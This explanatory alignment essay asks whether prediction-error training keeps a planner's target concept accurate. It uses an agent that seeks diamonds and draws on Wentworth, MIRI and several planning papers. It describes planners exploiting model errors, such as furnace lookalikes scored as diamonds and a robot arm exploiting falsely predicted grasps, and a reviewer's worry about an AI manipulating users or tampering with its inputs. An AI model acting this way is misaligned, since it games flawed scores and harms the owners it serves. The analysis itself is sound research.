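# Does prediction error keep a planner's internal concepts accurate in the states it seeks out?

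## The planner, its world model and the argument that feedback corrects its concepts

In model-based planning, an artificial agent simulates its options before it acts. The agent has a learned world model, which predicts what will follow from an action, and a planner, which runs possible sequences of actions through the world model and picks the one that scores best. Engineers in robotics and industrial control have long used hand-written models for this. Much recent work instead uses latent world models, which are learned from data and make predictions in a compressed internal description of the scene.

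A world model learns by comparing its predictions with observations, which are whatever the agent's sensors or data stream deliver. The mismatch is the prediction error, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a numerical measure of it, the loss. A latent world model may compare internal descriptions instead of raw images, but its predictions are still checked against sensor data, because the model encodes the next image and compares its prediction with the result. Researchers also tend to choose between world models by their prediction error on data held back from training. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as current practice and disputes the assumption behind it, that a lower prediction error yields better control.

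AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, raises a related question. Suppose the planner aims at one of the world model's own concepts. Prediction error keeps improving the model as a whole, but does it also keep that concept accurate, even in the unusual states the planner seeks out to satisfy it? One argument that it does is that the planner reaches those states, so mistakes about them produce prediction errors, which training then removes. The reply is that training scores only predicted observations, so the concept can be wrong in those states without increasing prediction error.

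### An agent that looks for diamonds

Suppose an agent's owner wants diamonds. The agent can dig for them, buy them, or use its workshop furnace to make clear, sparkling stones that look like them. Its observations are frames from a camera. From the frames so far, its world model computes internal quantities. Some of these, called latent variables, represent things that no frame shows directly, such as a stone's hardness or composition. A concept is a latent variable, or a function of several, that the model uses to sort states of the world. "Diamond present" is one such concept. It is the target concept if the planner scores each plan by how strongly the model predicts that the concept will apply when the plan ends.

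The model's latent variables have values z. Given an action a, the model computes their next values, z′ = f(z, a), and from them a predicted observation, g(z′). The target concept is another function of the latent variables, c(z), with values between 0 and 1. The planner looks for the sequence of actions that makes c highest.

Predictive accuracy is how well g(z′) matches the frame that arrives. Concept accuracy is how well c(z) matches D, the feature of the world it is supposed to represent. D is 1 if the stone in the tray is diamond and 0 if it isn't. Training reduces the mismatch between predicted and actual frames. D is not a term in that mismatch, and c affects it only if the predicted frames depend on c.

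The definition of D also depends on what the owner wanted. Measuring a laboratory-grown diamond, for instance, can't settle whether it should count. The example defines D by composition, which includes laboratory-grown stones and excludes imitations.

In the lookalike case, suppose every clear, faceted, brilliant stone in the training data happened to be a diamond. A concept that amounts to "clear, faceted and brilliant" sorts all the training stones correctly. The agent then makes a hundred stones of cubic zirconia, a synthetic crystal that jewellers sell as a diamond substitute, and puts them under the camera. If the camera is too coarse to pick up the optical differences, the model predicts every frame correctly, but its concept misclassifies all hundred stones as diamonds. This is a silent error, meaning that the concept is wrong even though every observation matches the prediction.

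A scale under the tray may reveal the mistake. Cubic zirconia is more than one and a half times as dense as diamond, so a model that represents the stones as diamonds will predict the wrong weight.

They may also not change, because the mistake can be in either of two places. The model may have misidentified the stone as a diamond. It then predicts a diamond's weight and resistance to scratching, and observations could contradict either prediction. Alternatively, the target may be overbroad. The world model correctly represents the stone as zirconia and predicts its weight to the milligram, but the target concept still counts it as a diamond, because c depends on clarity and brilliance and ignores composition. More instruments would not fix an overbroad target, because the predictions are already right and the planner's score leaves out a distinction that the model represents.

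An agent that misidentifies stones is easy to confuse with one whose target is too broad, because both fill a tray with zirconia and go on making more. Failed predictions can reveal a misidentified stone, but an overbroad target produces none, so detecting it takes different evidence.

### Aiming a search at a learned concept

The accuracy of a concept under search matters a great deal for "Just Retarget the Search", a proposal by the alignment researcher John Wentworth in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Wentworth asks what one could do with very good tools for interpretability, the study of what the internals of a trained network represent. He proposes finding the internal concept that corresponds to what people want the AI to pursue, finding the internal process that searches for plans, and rewiring that search to aim at the concept. The proposal assumes that trained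 systems contain recognisable, human-like concepts and a search process general enough to accept a new goal.

Wentworth expects that finding the concept will be less like selecting a ready-made one and more like writing out the intended target in the AI's internal language. He thinks people would have to redo the retargeting regularly while the system trains. He doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal, and he warns that the target may stop being coherent if the AI's way of dividing up the world changes. He still includes the idea in both the 2023 version of *The Plan*, his recurring statement of research strategy, and its 2025 update, in which researchers look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then point the AI at it.

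A commenter on the 2022 post doubts that the systems people care about will do retargetable search at all, because search takes a lot of compute. A system might instead generate ten plans and choose among them, in which case most of the planning happens when it generates the ten. If they are all familiar ways of getting diamonds, even an imprecise concept of diamond is good enough to choose among them.

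Errors in a concept matter much more when the planner searches widely. Suppose the concept misclassifies one in a thousand of the stones that the agent would ordinarily come across. That error rate would be tolerable for a collector who takes stones as they come, but a planner compares plans and keeps the one with the highest score. If digging yields one diamond a week, the furnace yields a hundred lookalikes a week, and the concept counts both as diamonds, then the furnace plan scores a hundred times higher and the planner chooses it because of the error. When the error is in the world model, choosing a plan because the model overrates it is called model exploitation. An error rate measured on ordinary stones is therefore weak evidence of the error rate among the stones that a search will turn up.

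An earlier source of the optimism about concepts is Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020), which claims that any model of the real world with high enough general predictive power will have a model of human values embedded in it. He reasons that such a model has to predict humans, and humans are the part of the world where human values exist. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict any observation that involves their values, so in that sense it would contain everything there is to know about those values.

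The essay immediately qualifies the claim: "predictive power alone is not sufficient to define human values". The simulation lacks the embedding, the mapping that specifies which pattern among the molecules is the values. Without it, nobody can point to the values and use them as a target. Wentworth notes that the same is true of trees, and it is also true of diamonds. A simulation of every atom in the tray would predict the reading on the scale and the result of a scratch test, yet it need not have a variable for "diamond". One can define any number of functions over those atoms, including "diamond" and "diamond or zirconia", and the simulation predicts equally well whichever of them a planner takes as its target.

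Wentworth fills part of this gap with the idea of a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. At a distance from a tree, noise has wiped out information about the exact position of each molecule, but some broader facts about the tree still matter. A real network can't track every molecule, so it would benefit from storing summaries of this kind. As evidence, he cites networks trained for prediction in which something simple, such as one neuron or one direction in activation space, responds to trees.

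He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for predictive power end up with a simple embedding of human values. If they do, he gives a 10 to 20% chance that further training on data about what people want produces an aligned system by using that embedding. He puts the chance of both steps happening at about 10% in the short term, roughly the product of those two figures, and perhaps half that in the long run.

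In the discussion under the essay, Wentworth says he is confident that the inputs to human values, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that the values themselves are. He adds that nearly everyone he had talked to about the essay missed this distinction. The claim about inputs is enough for the diamond agent. Diamond has a cluster of stable properties, which makes it a very strong candidate for a natural concept. If an agent failed to keep its concept of diamond accurate, that would be a bad sign for any vaguer concept.

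But the essay's claim only makes it likely that a good predictor contains something close to the right concept somewhere. It doesn't settle whether that concept still applies correctly to the strange stones that a hard search produces. Another participant in the discussion, who agreed with much of the essay, listed detecting when concepts break down in unfamiliar situations among the work still to do.

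### The argument in four premises

The further support would have to come from feedback. No single author seems to have set out the whole argument, and some of the people who supply parts of it reject where it leads. Put together, it needs four premises:

1. The planner visits the states it aims for.
2. If the target concept is wrong in those states, some prediction about them is wrong as well.
3. The resulting error signal repairs the target concept, and doesn't merely patch some other part of the model.
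4. The repair comes before lasting harm, and before the planner finds the next error.

In the best case, feedback corrects the planner's concept of a diamond. The planner chooses the furnace, and the agent uses a week of the owner's furnace time to produce a tray of zirconia. The world model represents the stones as diamonds and predicts their weight accordingly, but they weigh over 50% more than predicted. Training then changes the model until it distinguishes the two kinds of stone and "diamond present" no longer applies to zirconia.

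This argument is appealing because it implies that correction happens where the planner needs it. The concept can stay wrong indefinitely about stones on the sea floor, because no plan involves them. A wide search, which earlier seemed to threaten the concept, would on this argument collect the data that corrects it.

Feedback can already correct a world model's predictions in states that a planner seeks out. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) notes that a planner's actions may lead outside the expert demonstrations used to train its world model, where the model is inaccurate. One of the paper's remedies is to use a simulator to find what would really have happened in the planner's trajectories, then train the model further on the corrected versions. This supports the premise that planners go where their models are weak, and shows that an error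 signal can improve a model there. But the training corrects predictions of what follows an action, and a concept computed from those predictions may or may not improve with them. The simulator also supplies the correct outcome, which is more information than a camera would provide.

*AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, gives the plainest statement of premises 2 and 3, that errors show up and that training then repairs them. The list comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing alignment research group. Item 21 holds that "when you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions". It also holds that if the system's way of forming beliefs is broken, the loss on its predictions exposes that too, and gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, fixes it in a way that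 fits easily with everything else the system predicts.

According to the same item, feedback doesn't correct a system's goals in this way. If the system's behaviour fits the loss on a range of test cases but goes wrong outside that range, nothing in its environment corrects it. MIRI concludes that capabilities will generalise further than alignment.

A target concept belongs with both the beliefs and the goals, because it is part of the world model and the planner's score depends on it. When the planner misidentifies the stone, it has a false belief, and item 21 gives some reason to expect correction. If the target is overbroad instead, every belief about the stone is true. An optimist can therefore borrow MIRI's reasoning about beliefs for the first fault but needs a different argument for the second.

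Neither Wentworth nor MIRI argues for premise 4, that the repair comes soon enough. This is a claim about relative speeds, and real gemstones show why it isn't trivial. Jewellers can detect cubic zirconia with a small probe that measures how well a stone conducts heat, because diamond conducts heat far better. Moissanite, a form of silicon carbide, conducts heat well enough to pass many of the same probes. If the probe's readings led an agent to exclude zirconia from its concept of diamond, the agent could turn to moissanite next, and its owner would need a different test. The sequence might end after two or three rounds, but the agent might already have sold the mine to pay for furnaces during the first.

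### The reply

The reply is that premise 2 is false, because a wrong concept need not yield wrong predictions. Training scores predicted observations, and the concept affects the score only through those predictions. If changing c from 1 to 0 for some stone would leave every predicted frame the same, the loss would also be the same, and gradient descent has no signal for correcting c. However often the planner visits the state, the data match its predictions and the concept stays as it was. Whether training could repair the concept in response to an error, and how quickly, doesn't matter here because there is no prediction error.

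Item 19 of MIRI's list makes a related point about goals, that there is no known way to use loss functions, sensory inputs or rewards to make anything inside a system point at particular objects and properties in the environment, as opposed to "relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward". It says this might still happen by accident, as it partly did in humans. It gives the example of a webcam, where no known function of the input picks out only safe worlds. The diamond agent's camera has the same limitation on a smaller scale, because many arrangements of matter would produce the same frame, including some that contain no diamond.

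A reviewer of *Alignment By Default* raises this problem for an AI that learns human values from people. Such an AI may come to manipulate those people or tamper with its own input channels. The reviewer argues that once it can do this, it is no longer clear that it can infer the correct values, even if it correctly predicts everything observable. The reviewer's example is the hypothesis that the user is only pretending to be human and has completely alien values. This hypothesis predicts the user's behaviour as well as the ordinary interpretation does, so observing that behaviour gives the AI no evidence against it.

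The reply succeeds if there is even one silent error in a state that the planner can reach and scores highly. Correction may make the problem worse over time, because each round of training removes errors that show up as prediction error and leaves the silent ones, which become a growing share of those that remain.

The optimist can reply that a useful concept usually feeds several predictions. If the model uses "diamond" to predict weight, hardness, resale price and what the jeweller will say, most errors in the concept will make at least one of those predictions wrong, and an agent that sells misidentified stones will eventually get a complaint from a buyer. This is a good answer for the misidentified stone, though its strength depends on how many of the model's predictions use the concept and how many of those the agent gets to check. It doesn't address the overbroad target, because in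 that case the model had already predicted the buyer's complaint, so the complaint produces no prediction error.

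## Whether the planner collects data where its concept is wrong

Premise 1 is that the planner visits the states it aims for. To test this premise separately from the others, suppose that a visit always reveals a state's true worth, and that training then corrects the model's rating of that state. The diamond agent would have an honest jeweller next to the tray who counts the real diamonds in every batch. The jeweller could still correct only mistakes about stones that the agent brings in. The planner chooses those stones, and it goes to states that the model overrates and avoids states that the model underrates.

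### Why search favours overrated states

Suppose a planner's estimates of its options' values are right on average, but each one is a little too high or too low. The top-ranked option probably ranks first partly because its estimate is too high. Someone who always picks the highest estimate should therefore expect some disappointment, even if no single estimate is biased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

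To prove this, let B be the option with the highest true value. The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for B, or B would have won. Because the estimates are unbiased, the estimate for B equals B's true value on average, and B's true value is at least as high as the winner's. So the winning estimate is, on average, at least as high as the winner's true value.

The disappointment grows with the number of options. If every option is worth 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of three estimates averages about 0.85, the highest of a hundred about 2.5, and the highest of a thousand about 3.2.

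Planners can compare far more options than that. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) includes as a baseline the cross-entropy method, a standard planner that repeatedly samples action sequences and concentrates on the best ones. For each decision, it ran 9,000 imagined sequences through the world model, and the agent carried out one. A single model made all 9,000 predictions, so their errors were not independent and the gap was probably smaller than the figures above imply.

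Ross and Bagnell (2012) point out in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model may greatly underestimate the cost of entering a region its training data rarely cover, and that a planner that minimises cost will then go there.

All this helps the argument that feedback corrects concepts, because the planner seeks out the states it overrates. Suppose there are n states, each with a fixed payoff that a single visit reveals, and the planner always goes to the state it currently rates highest. Each state can fall short of its rating only once, so after at most n such shortfalls the planner settles in a state that it rates correctly. It then rates no other state higher, so any remaining overestimates don't draw it away. This is the strongest case for premise 1, but it depends on n being small enough for the planner to get through the overrated states,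 which is a question for premise 4.

### A state that the planner never tries

The same reasoning doesn't cover states that the model underrates. Take three states with these values:

| State | Model's rating at the start | True value | Model's rating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The planner goes to X first, receives 2 instead of 10, and corrects its rating. Z now has the highest rating, so the planner goes there and receives the 5 it predicted. It stays at Z from then on. Y would have yielded 8, but the planner would only try Y if every other rating fell below 1.

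The model's average error over the three states drops from 5 to about 2.3. The remaining error all comes from Y, whose rating is still off by 7. The error on the data that the agent has recently collected is now zero, so a developer who tests the model on that data will find nothing wrong with it.

Modest overestimates can survive too. Suppose the model rates a fourth state, W, at 4 when it is really worth 0. The planner never goes to W, because Z is worth 5. The error does no harm while Z is available. But if Z becomes unavailable, W has the highest remaining rating, so the planner goes there next. It discovers that W is worthless and returns to X, which is worth 2, because it still rates Y lower than that.

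The diamond agent's concept can be wrong in the same two ways. Counting zirconia as diamond is like overrating X. The agent makes zirconia, the jeweller rejects it, and the concept improves. But a concept that amounts to "clear, faceted and brilliant" also leaves out uncut diamonds, many of which look like dull, greasy pebbles. An agent with this concept would throw them away with the gravel. The jeweller would never see them, so the concept would go on excluding them.

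This result is tolerable for an owner who mainly fears a tray full of fakes. The planner wastes some time on zirconia and then stops, and the lost pebbles are only a missed opportunity. The optimist can fairly say that the remaining mistakes are mostly ones the planner doesn't act on.

That defence is weaker for concepts that a planner uses to avoid states. Suppose the agent must avoid plans that endanger a worker. It rejects every plan that the model classes as dangerous, including some harmless ones, so it never learns that those were harmless. If the model classes a dangerous plan as safe, the agent may carry it out and discover the error only through an accident.

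At Z, the planner is in what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined this in 1993 as a situation in which each player does what is best given their beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the game. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes. For example, a gem dealer who believes that a rival would answer any price cut with a ruinous price war will never cut prices, and so will never find out that the rival would have done nothing. A Nash equilibrium is stricter, because each player's strategy has to be the best response to what the others would really do.

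The planner at Z is a one-player case. It makes the best choice given its ratings, which are correct about every state it visits. Collecting more data doesn't help, because all the new data come from Z and agree with the model.

### Learners who only find out about what they try

People show the same pattern. *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) reports five experiments with a computer game in which students met a series of beans and chose whether to eat each one. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles. In the first experiment, a good bean added 10 units of energy and a bad one took away 10. No simple rule about shape or speckles separated the good beans from the bad ones. A student who declined a bean learned nothing about it.

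In that experiment, 88 students saw 36 different beans three times each and then classified beans as good or bad without feedback. They correctly classified 77% of the bad beans they had seen during the game, but only 61% of the good ones. Guessing would have given 50% for both.

The second experiment, with 208 students, tested whether the difference between good and bad beans arose because losses make a stronger impression than gains. The experimenters told half the students what each bean they declined would have done. The difference disappeared in that group and remained in the other. If it had come from losses being more memorable, the fully informed students should have shown it too.

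Two further experiments made some of the students more willing to accept beans. In one, half the students gained 10 points for accepting a good bean and lost only 2 for a bad one, while the rest gained 2 and lost 10. The first group accepted 73% of the beans and the second accepted 63%. The first group still learned the bad beans better than the good ones, but by a smaller margin.

The last experiment comes closest to the example of X and Y. Each of 75 students read a note, supposedly from a successful earlier player, that either recommended round beans with few speckles or warned against them. Either kind of note could be false. Students who read a false recommendation tended to eat the beans at first, as the planner goes to X, but by the fourth of the fifteen times such a bean came up, they avoided it as often as students who had read a truthful warning. Most students who read a false warning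 avoided the beans throughout the game, and many still misclassified them at the end. Among all students for whom the beans were in fact good, the number of times a student ate them correlated at 0.89 with accuracy in the final test.

People bring other habits to a game like this. Fazio and colleagues found, for instance, that students judged unfamiliar beans too negatively even after full feedback. A simulation can leave such habits out. In *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning* (2003), Eiser, Fazio and colleagues used gradient descent to train a small neural network on the same task. The network classified all 36 beans correctly when it received feedback on every bean. When it received feedback only on the beans it "ate", it correctly classified an average of 17.5 of the 18 bad beans but only 12.6 of the 18 good ones.

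The network's mistakes also spread to beans it had never encountered. The researchers tested it on 64 of these, and its average rating was slightly positive when all beans had given feedback in training and clearly negative when only eaten beans had. In the table of X, Y and Z, each state has its own entry, so correcting X does not change Y. A network uses the same parameters for many states, so a bad experience in one state can lower its rating of others it has yet to try. Sharing parameters can also help the planner, since a good experience can raise the rating of a similar state that it would otherwise avoid. In this simulation, the harmful effect was larger.

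Eiser and colleagues then built a version that sometimes ate beans it expected to be bad. When its tendency to take risks was strong enough, it learned good and bad beans about equally well. But the riskier networks sometimes ran out of energy and "died" before they had learned enough. With feedback only on eaten beans, the researchers had to discard nine runs to get ten complete ones, while they discarded none at the more cautious settings.

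In the examples so far, the learner starts with a mistaken rating, but bad luck can also create one. Suppose one option gives a reward of 12 or 0 with equal chances, so that it is worth 6 on average, and another always gives 5. A learner that knows about the steady option tries the variable one and rates it by its average reward so far. Half the time the first reward is 0, and the learner switches to the steady option and never returns, even though the variable option is better on average. If the first reward is 12, the learner keeps choosing the variable option, and later rewards bring its inflated rating down.

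Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. People and organisations seem to avoid risk, and the usual explanation is a trait such as dislike of uncertainty. Denrell and March offered the hot stove effect as an alternative. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the theory to learners who try an unpromising option less often without dropping it, so occasional visits to Y may not remove the bias.

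### Refitting the model on the planner's own data

Engineers have long dealt with overrated states by letting the planner visit them. Richard Sutton's 1991 Dyna architecture alternates between acting, improving a model with the results, and planning with the improved model. In 1997 Atkeson and Schaal fitted a model to a person's demonstrations, ran the controller that performed best in the model, added the resulting data and refitted the model. Abbeel and Ng proved in 2005 that a procedure of this kind finds a controller as good as the demonstrator, provided that the model can represent the real system exactly.

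Ross and Bagnell removed that last condition, which real systems rarely meet. They begin with the method that involves no refitting, in which an engineer collects data once, fits a model and computes a plan. They compare the real cost of this plan with the real cost of any rival plan, and prove that the difference is at most

planning error + ½ × (mismatch of the plan + mismatch of the rival) × H × prediction error.

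The planning error is how much worse the plan is than the rival, according to the model. The prediction error is an average over the training data. H is a factor that converts errors about the next state into lost performance, and it grows roughly with the square of how far ahead the planner plans. A plan's mismatch is the largest ratio, over all pairs of state and action, of the pair's frequency under the plan to its frequency in the training data.

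The mismatch can be large. If one in a thousand training examples involves the furnace and the plan spends half its time there, the mismatch is at least 500. A model that is completely wrong about the furnace and right about everything else would still have an average prediction error of only a thousandth of the maximum. The engineer can't calculate the plan's mismatch in advance, because the plan depends on the model. Ross and Bagnell also show that in some cases the plan is as bad as the bound allows.

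Their remedy extends an earlier algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). In every round the agent collects half its new data by following the current plan, and the other half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's demonstrations. The model then trains on all the data so far, and the planner computes a new plan. With this procedure the bound becomes

planning error + mismatch of the rival × H × (error of the best available model + regret).

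The planning error is now an average over the rounds. Regret measures how much worse the successive models predicted than the best single model chosen in hindsight. With a suitable learning algorithm, regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

The formula no longer includes the plan's own mismatch, because the model now trains on data from wherever the plan leads. This is the closest result to a proof of premise 1's benefit. But the formula still includes the rival plan's mismatch. If the exploration data never include Y, the mismatch of the plan "go to Y" is infinite, and the theorem gives no guarantee about how the agent compares with that plan. If exploration covers X, Y and Z equally, the mismatch is 3. Refitting therefore removes the danger of the agent being drawn to X, but discovering Y depends on exploration data that someone has to supply.

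The share of exploration data in the total also must not shrink. When a model can't fit all the data, training may make it more accurate in the planner's usual surroundings but leave it inaccurate on a small set of exploration data. For this reason, Ross and Bagnell use equal amounts of data from exploration and from running the planner.

They tested the method on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state, which had to hover and then to circle an axis with its nose pointing inwards. The refitted models did well with all three sources of exploration data. Without refitting, models trained on a single source did well at hovering with only one of the three, in each version of that task. On the hovering task, Abbeel and Ng's method, which used the expert only in the first round, improved at first and then stopped improving. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of further exploration.

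The theorem requires the planner to find nearly optimal plans for each model, and some available model to predict the combined data well. Its guarantee applies to the best plan from all the rounds, or to a random mixture of them, but not necessarily to the last plan. It also assumes that the agent observes the state directly and knows from the start how every state and action is scored. The diamond agent observes only camera frames and has to rely on its own concept of a diamond, whose accuracy is in question.

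The theorem also does not guarantee that the final model is accurate in general. It limits how poorly the agent performs, and an agent can perform well with a model that is badly wrong about states that neither the plan nor the exploration data reach.

### Algorithms that explore deliberately

Other algorithms make the agent seek out states like Y. One is E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. It counts a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate the results reliably. From a known state, it computes one plan that collects as much reward as possible while staying among known states, and another that tries to reach an unknown state soon.

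Kearns and Singh prove that the agent either can already earn nearly as much reward as the best possible plan would, or has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state within the planning horizon. A state stays unknown for only a limited number of visits, so exploration eventually ends. The number of steps needed grows polynomially with the number of states, whereas undirected exploration can take exponentially long.

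R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in the same year, gets a similar guarantee with a single plan. Until the agent has learned the result of an action in a state, the model treats the action as leading to the highest possible payoff. The planner maximises payoff in this overoptimistic model. In the example, if the highest possible payoff is 10, X, Y and Z all start with a rating of 10. The planner tries each of them, learns that their payoffs are 2, 8 and 5, and settles at Y.

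R-max thus avoids the problem with Y by turning every underestimate into an overestimate, which a visit can correct. But the agent ignores whatever it already believed about places it hasn't tested, so it may carry out plans that it had good reason to rate badly. When the agent discounts future payoffs, E3's guarantee compares it with the best possible from the state where it ends up, so damage it did on the way, such as flooding a mine to see what would happen, doesn't count against it.

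Both algorithms assume a finite set of states, an environment that responds to the same action in the same state with fixed probabilities, and an agent that observes its state and payoff. Even when these conditions hold, the amount of data required is a problem. In the version of R-max's guarantee that Ross and Bagnell cite, the data needed grows with the square of the number of states, and halving the tolerated shortfall multiplies it by eight. A camera with 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, can produce 2 to the power of 10,000 different frames.

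An agent that learns from images therefore has to group frames and treat each group as one state, and the grouping depends on its concepts. If the agent's internal description doesn't distinguish a tray of zirconia from a tray of diamonds, it will count the zirconia as a familiar state because it has seen so many diamonds. The rule for investigating unfamiliar stones then has no effect. Many practical planners also do the opposite of R-max and penalise plans when the model's predictions are uncertain, which keeps them away from Y for longer.

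### A planner that exploited imagined grasps

Sommer and Schilling recently tested whether a planner's own data can correct its concepts. Their system, RP1, is a small neural network that learns to improve a plan. It uses a pretrained latent world model that stays fixed while the planner trains. In one set of tasks, a simulated robot arm has to pick up a cube and move it to a goal position, observing the scene only through images.

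When the researchers examined the arm's failures, they found that LeWorldModel, one of their two world models, often predicted success for grasps that had missed. The arm would close its gripper next to the cube, and the model would predict that the cube moved with it. The planner exploited this error even though the researchers had limited its actions to within 2.5 standard deviations of those in the demonstrations, to keep it in regions the model had learned about. They point out that a better search could not have fixed the problem, because the fault was in the model.

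They corrected it with a procedure based on Dyna. In each round they ran the trained planners for 3,600 episodes and mixed the recordings in equal parts with the original expert data. They then trained the world model a little further on the mixture and retrained the planner on the new model. The equal mixture resembles Ross and Bagnell's, although here the world model had also first been trained on the expert data.

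After retraining, the arm's success rate rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM, the other world model. Retraining therefore removed about a third of the failures with LeWorldModel and more than half with PLDM. An arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of these tasks, so the researchers also report a "hard" score for the same runs, in which 56% counts as zero. That score rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with LeWorldModel and from 66.6% to 84.8% with PLDM.

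The models needed different numbers of rounds. On the validation tasks, which the researchers used to choose between rounds, LeWorldModel scored 93.00% after one round and 92.75% after two. PLDM scored 83.25% after one round and 90.33% after two, so stopping after one round would have missed most of its gain.

The result supports premise 1 for overrated plans. When the planner tried the false grasps, the recordings captured what really happened, and LeWorldModel predicted far fewer such grasps after training on them. The comparison doesn't show what caused the higher scores, because the world model also had extra training and the planner started afresh. Sommer and Schilling acknowledge that some exploitation remained and that they don't know when it will recur.

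The failed grasps also show that premise 1 needs more careful wording. The planner aimed for a state with the cube at the goal, but the arm arrived there with an empty gripper. Visiting the state its plan actually led to was enough to correct the model's predictions about grasping, but a failed grasp gives no evidence about whether the model would recognise success. Similarly, the diamond agent's model can learn about furnaces from one that cracks before it makes any stones, but its concept of a diamond isn't tested until there are stones in the tray.

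## What a prediction loss scores and what it leaves free

Once there are stones in the tray, the argument depends on premise 2, that if the target concept is wrong about the stones, some prediction about them must be wrong too. The honest jeweller made this true by telling the agent what each stone was. Without the jeweller, the agent has only its own predictions and the observations that follow. A model can get every prediction right and still misclassify the stones, and the formula for the loss shows why.

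### The loss depends only on predicted observations

Let h be the agent's history, meaning every observation it has received and every action it has taken, and let a be its next action. A world model assigns a probability p(o | h, a) to each possible next observation o. A standard loss is the average, over the training data, of

−ln p(o | h, a),

where o is the observation that actually followed. If the model gave that observation a probability of 99%, the cost is 0.01. If it gave it 1%, the cost is 4.6. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

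The latent variables help produce these probabilities, but only the probabilities appear in the loss. If two models assign the same probabilities for every history and action in the data, they have the same loss, even if the concept c applies to a stone in one model but not in the other.

Collecting more data of the same sort doesn't break the tie in loss between models with different concepts. For any history and action, the expected loss is the entropy of the true distribution of observations, which no model can reduce, plus a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence measures the mismatch between the true distribution and the predicted one, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Every model with perfect predictions therefore has the lowest possible loss, whatever its concepts are.

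Such models are easy to construct. Take the model from the first section, which updates its latent values with f and computes a frame from them with g. Let T be any reversible recoding of latent values, and build a second model that stores y = T(z) wherever the first stores z. The second model undoes the recoding before each computation and redoes it afterwards:

new f(y, a) = T(f(T⁻¹(y), a)) and new g(y) = g(T⁻¹(y)).

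The model predicts the same frames as before, so the loss is unchanged. But if T swaps the codes for diamond and zirconia and the planner still applies the old function c to the new values, c misclassifies every stone of both kinds.

Gradient descent is unlikely to swap two codes spontaneously. A more likely failure is that the model never learns to distinguish two things. If a diamond and a zirconia lead to the same frames under every sequence of actions in the data, the model can represent both with one latent value, "clear stone". It then predicts as well as a model with two values and needs less capacity. No function of its latent variables can separate the stones, so a better c could not fix the target, but it could fix a target that is only overbroad. In both cases, the gradient of the loss in the direction of the correction is zero.

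This argument holds only if the predictions stay the same for every history and action in the data. A model that predicts weight from its "diamond" variable fails this condition once the agent uses the scale. Among models with the same loss, the network's architecture, its starting point and any penalty on complexity help determine which one training selects. They may well select one with a good concept, but none of them depends on what is in the tray.

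### What an untested mistake costs

The loss grows as a difference becomes observable. Suppose the model mistakes every lookalike for a diamond and gives diamonds a 99% chance of passing an assay. When a lookalike fails the assay, the model's loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats. A model that had recognised the lookalike would have had almost no loss.

If the agent sends only 1% of its stones to the assayer, the average loss falls to 0.046 nats per stone. Spread over a frame of 100 by 100 pixels, this is less than five millionths of a nat per pixel, so a slightly better prediction of the shadows in the tray would lower the loss by the same amount. The furnace makes a hundred fakes a week. The chance that none of the first hundred goes to the assayer, which would leave the agent with no error signal that week, is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. The agent has to make about 300 fakes before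 the chance that none has been tested drops to 5%.

Small gradients can still add up over a long training run, and a model with enough capacity would probably learn to distinguish the two kinds of stone from repeated assays. But if no stone is ever assayed, and nothing else in the data separates the two kinds, failing to distinguish them never increases the prediction loss.

The theory of partially observed decision problems, in which an agent's actions affect a state that it can't see directly, has a general measure of how much observations reveal about that state. In *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) write the probabilities of the observations in each hidden state as one column of a matrix. They call the problem weakly revealing if the matrix has full rank and its smallest singular value is at least some positive number α.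 *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) extends the condition to several players and explains that it means no two different mixtures of hidden states produce the same distribution of observations.

The assay fits this scheme. The hidden states are "diamond" and "zirconia", and the possible observations for each stone are "no assay", "pass" and "fail". If 1% of stones go to the assayer and zirconia always fails, the matrix is:

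| Observation | Diamond | Zirconia |
|---|---|---|
| No assay | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Pass | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Fail | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The columns are nearly identical, and the smallest singular value is about 0.01. Without any assays, the columns would be identical and the value would be 0.

Liu and colleagues prove that in a weakly revealing problem an agent can find a nearly optimal plan from an amount of data that grows polynomially with 1/α and with the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps. They also prove that some growth with 1/α is unavoidable in general, so rare assays slow learning for any algorithm.

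Their algorithm keeps every model that explains the data almost as well as the best one, then follows the plan that looks best in the most favourable of these models. From the start, it excludes all models that violate the revealing condition. The theorem therefore assumes that the difference shows up in the observations, which premise 2 would have to establish.

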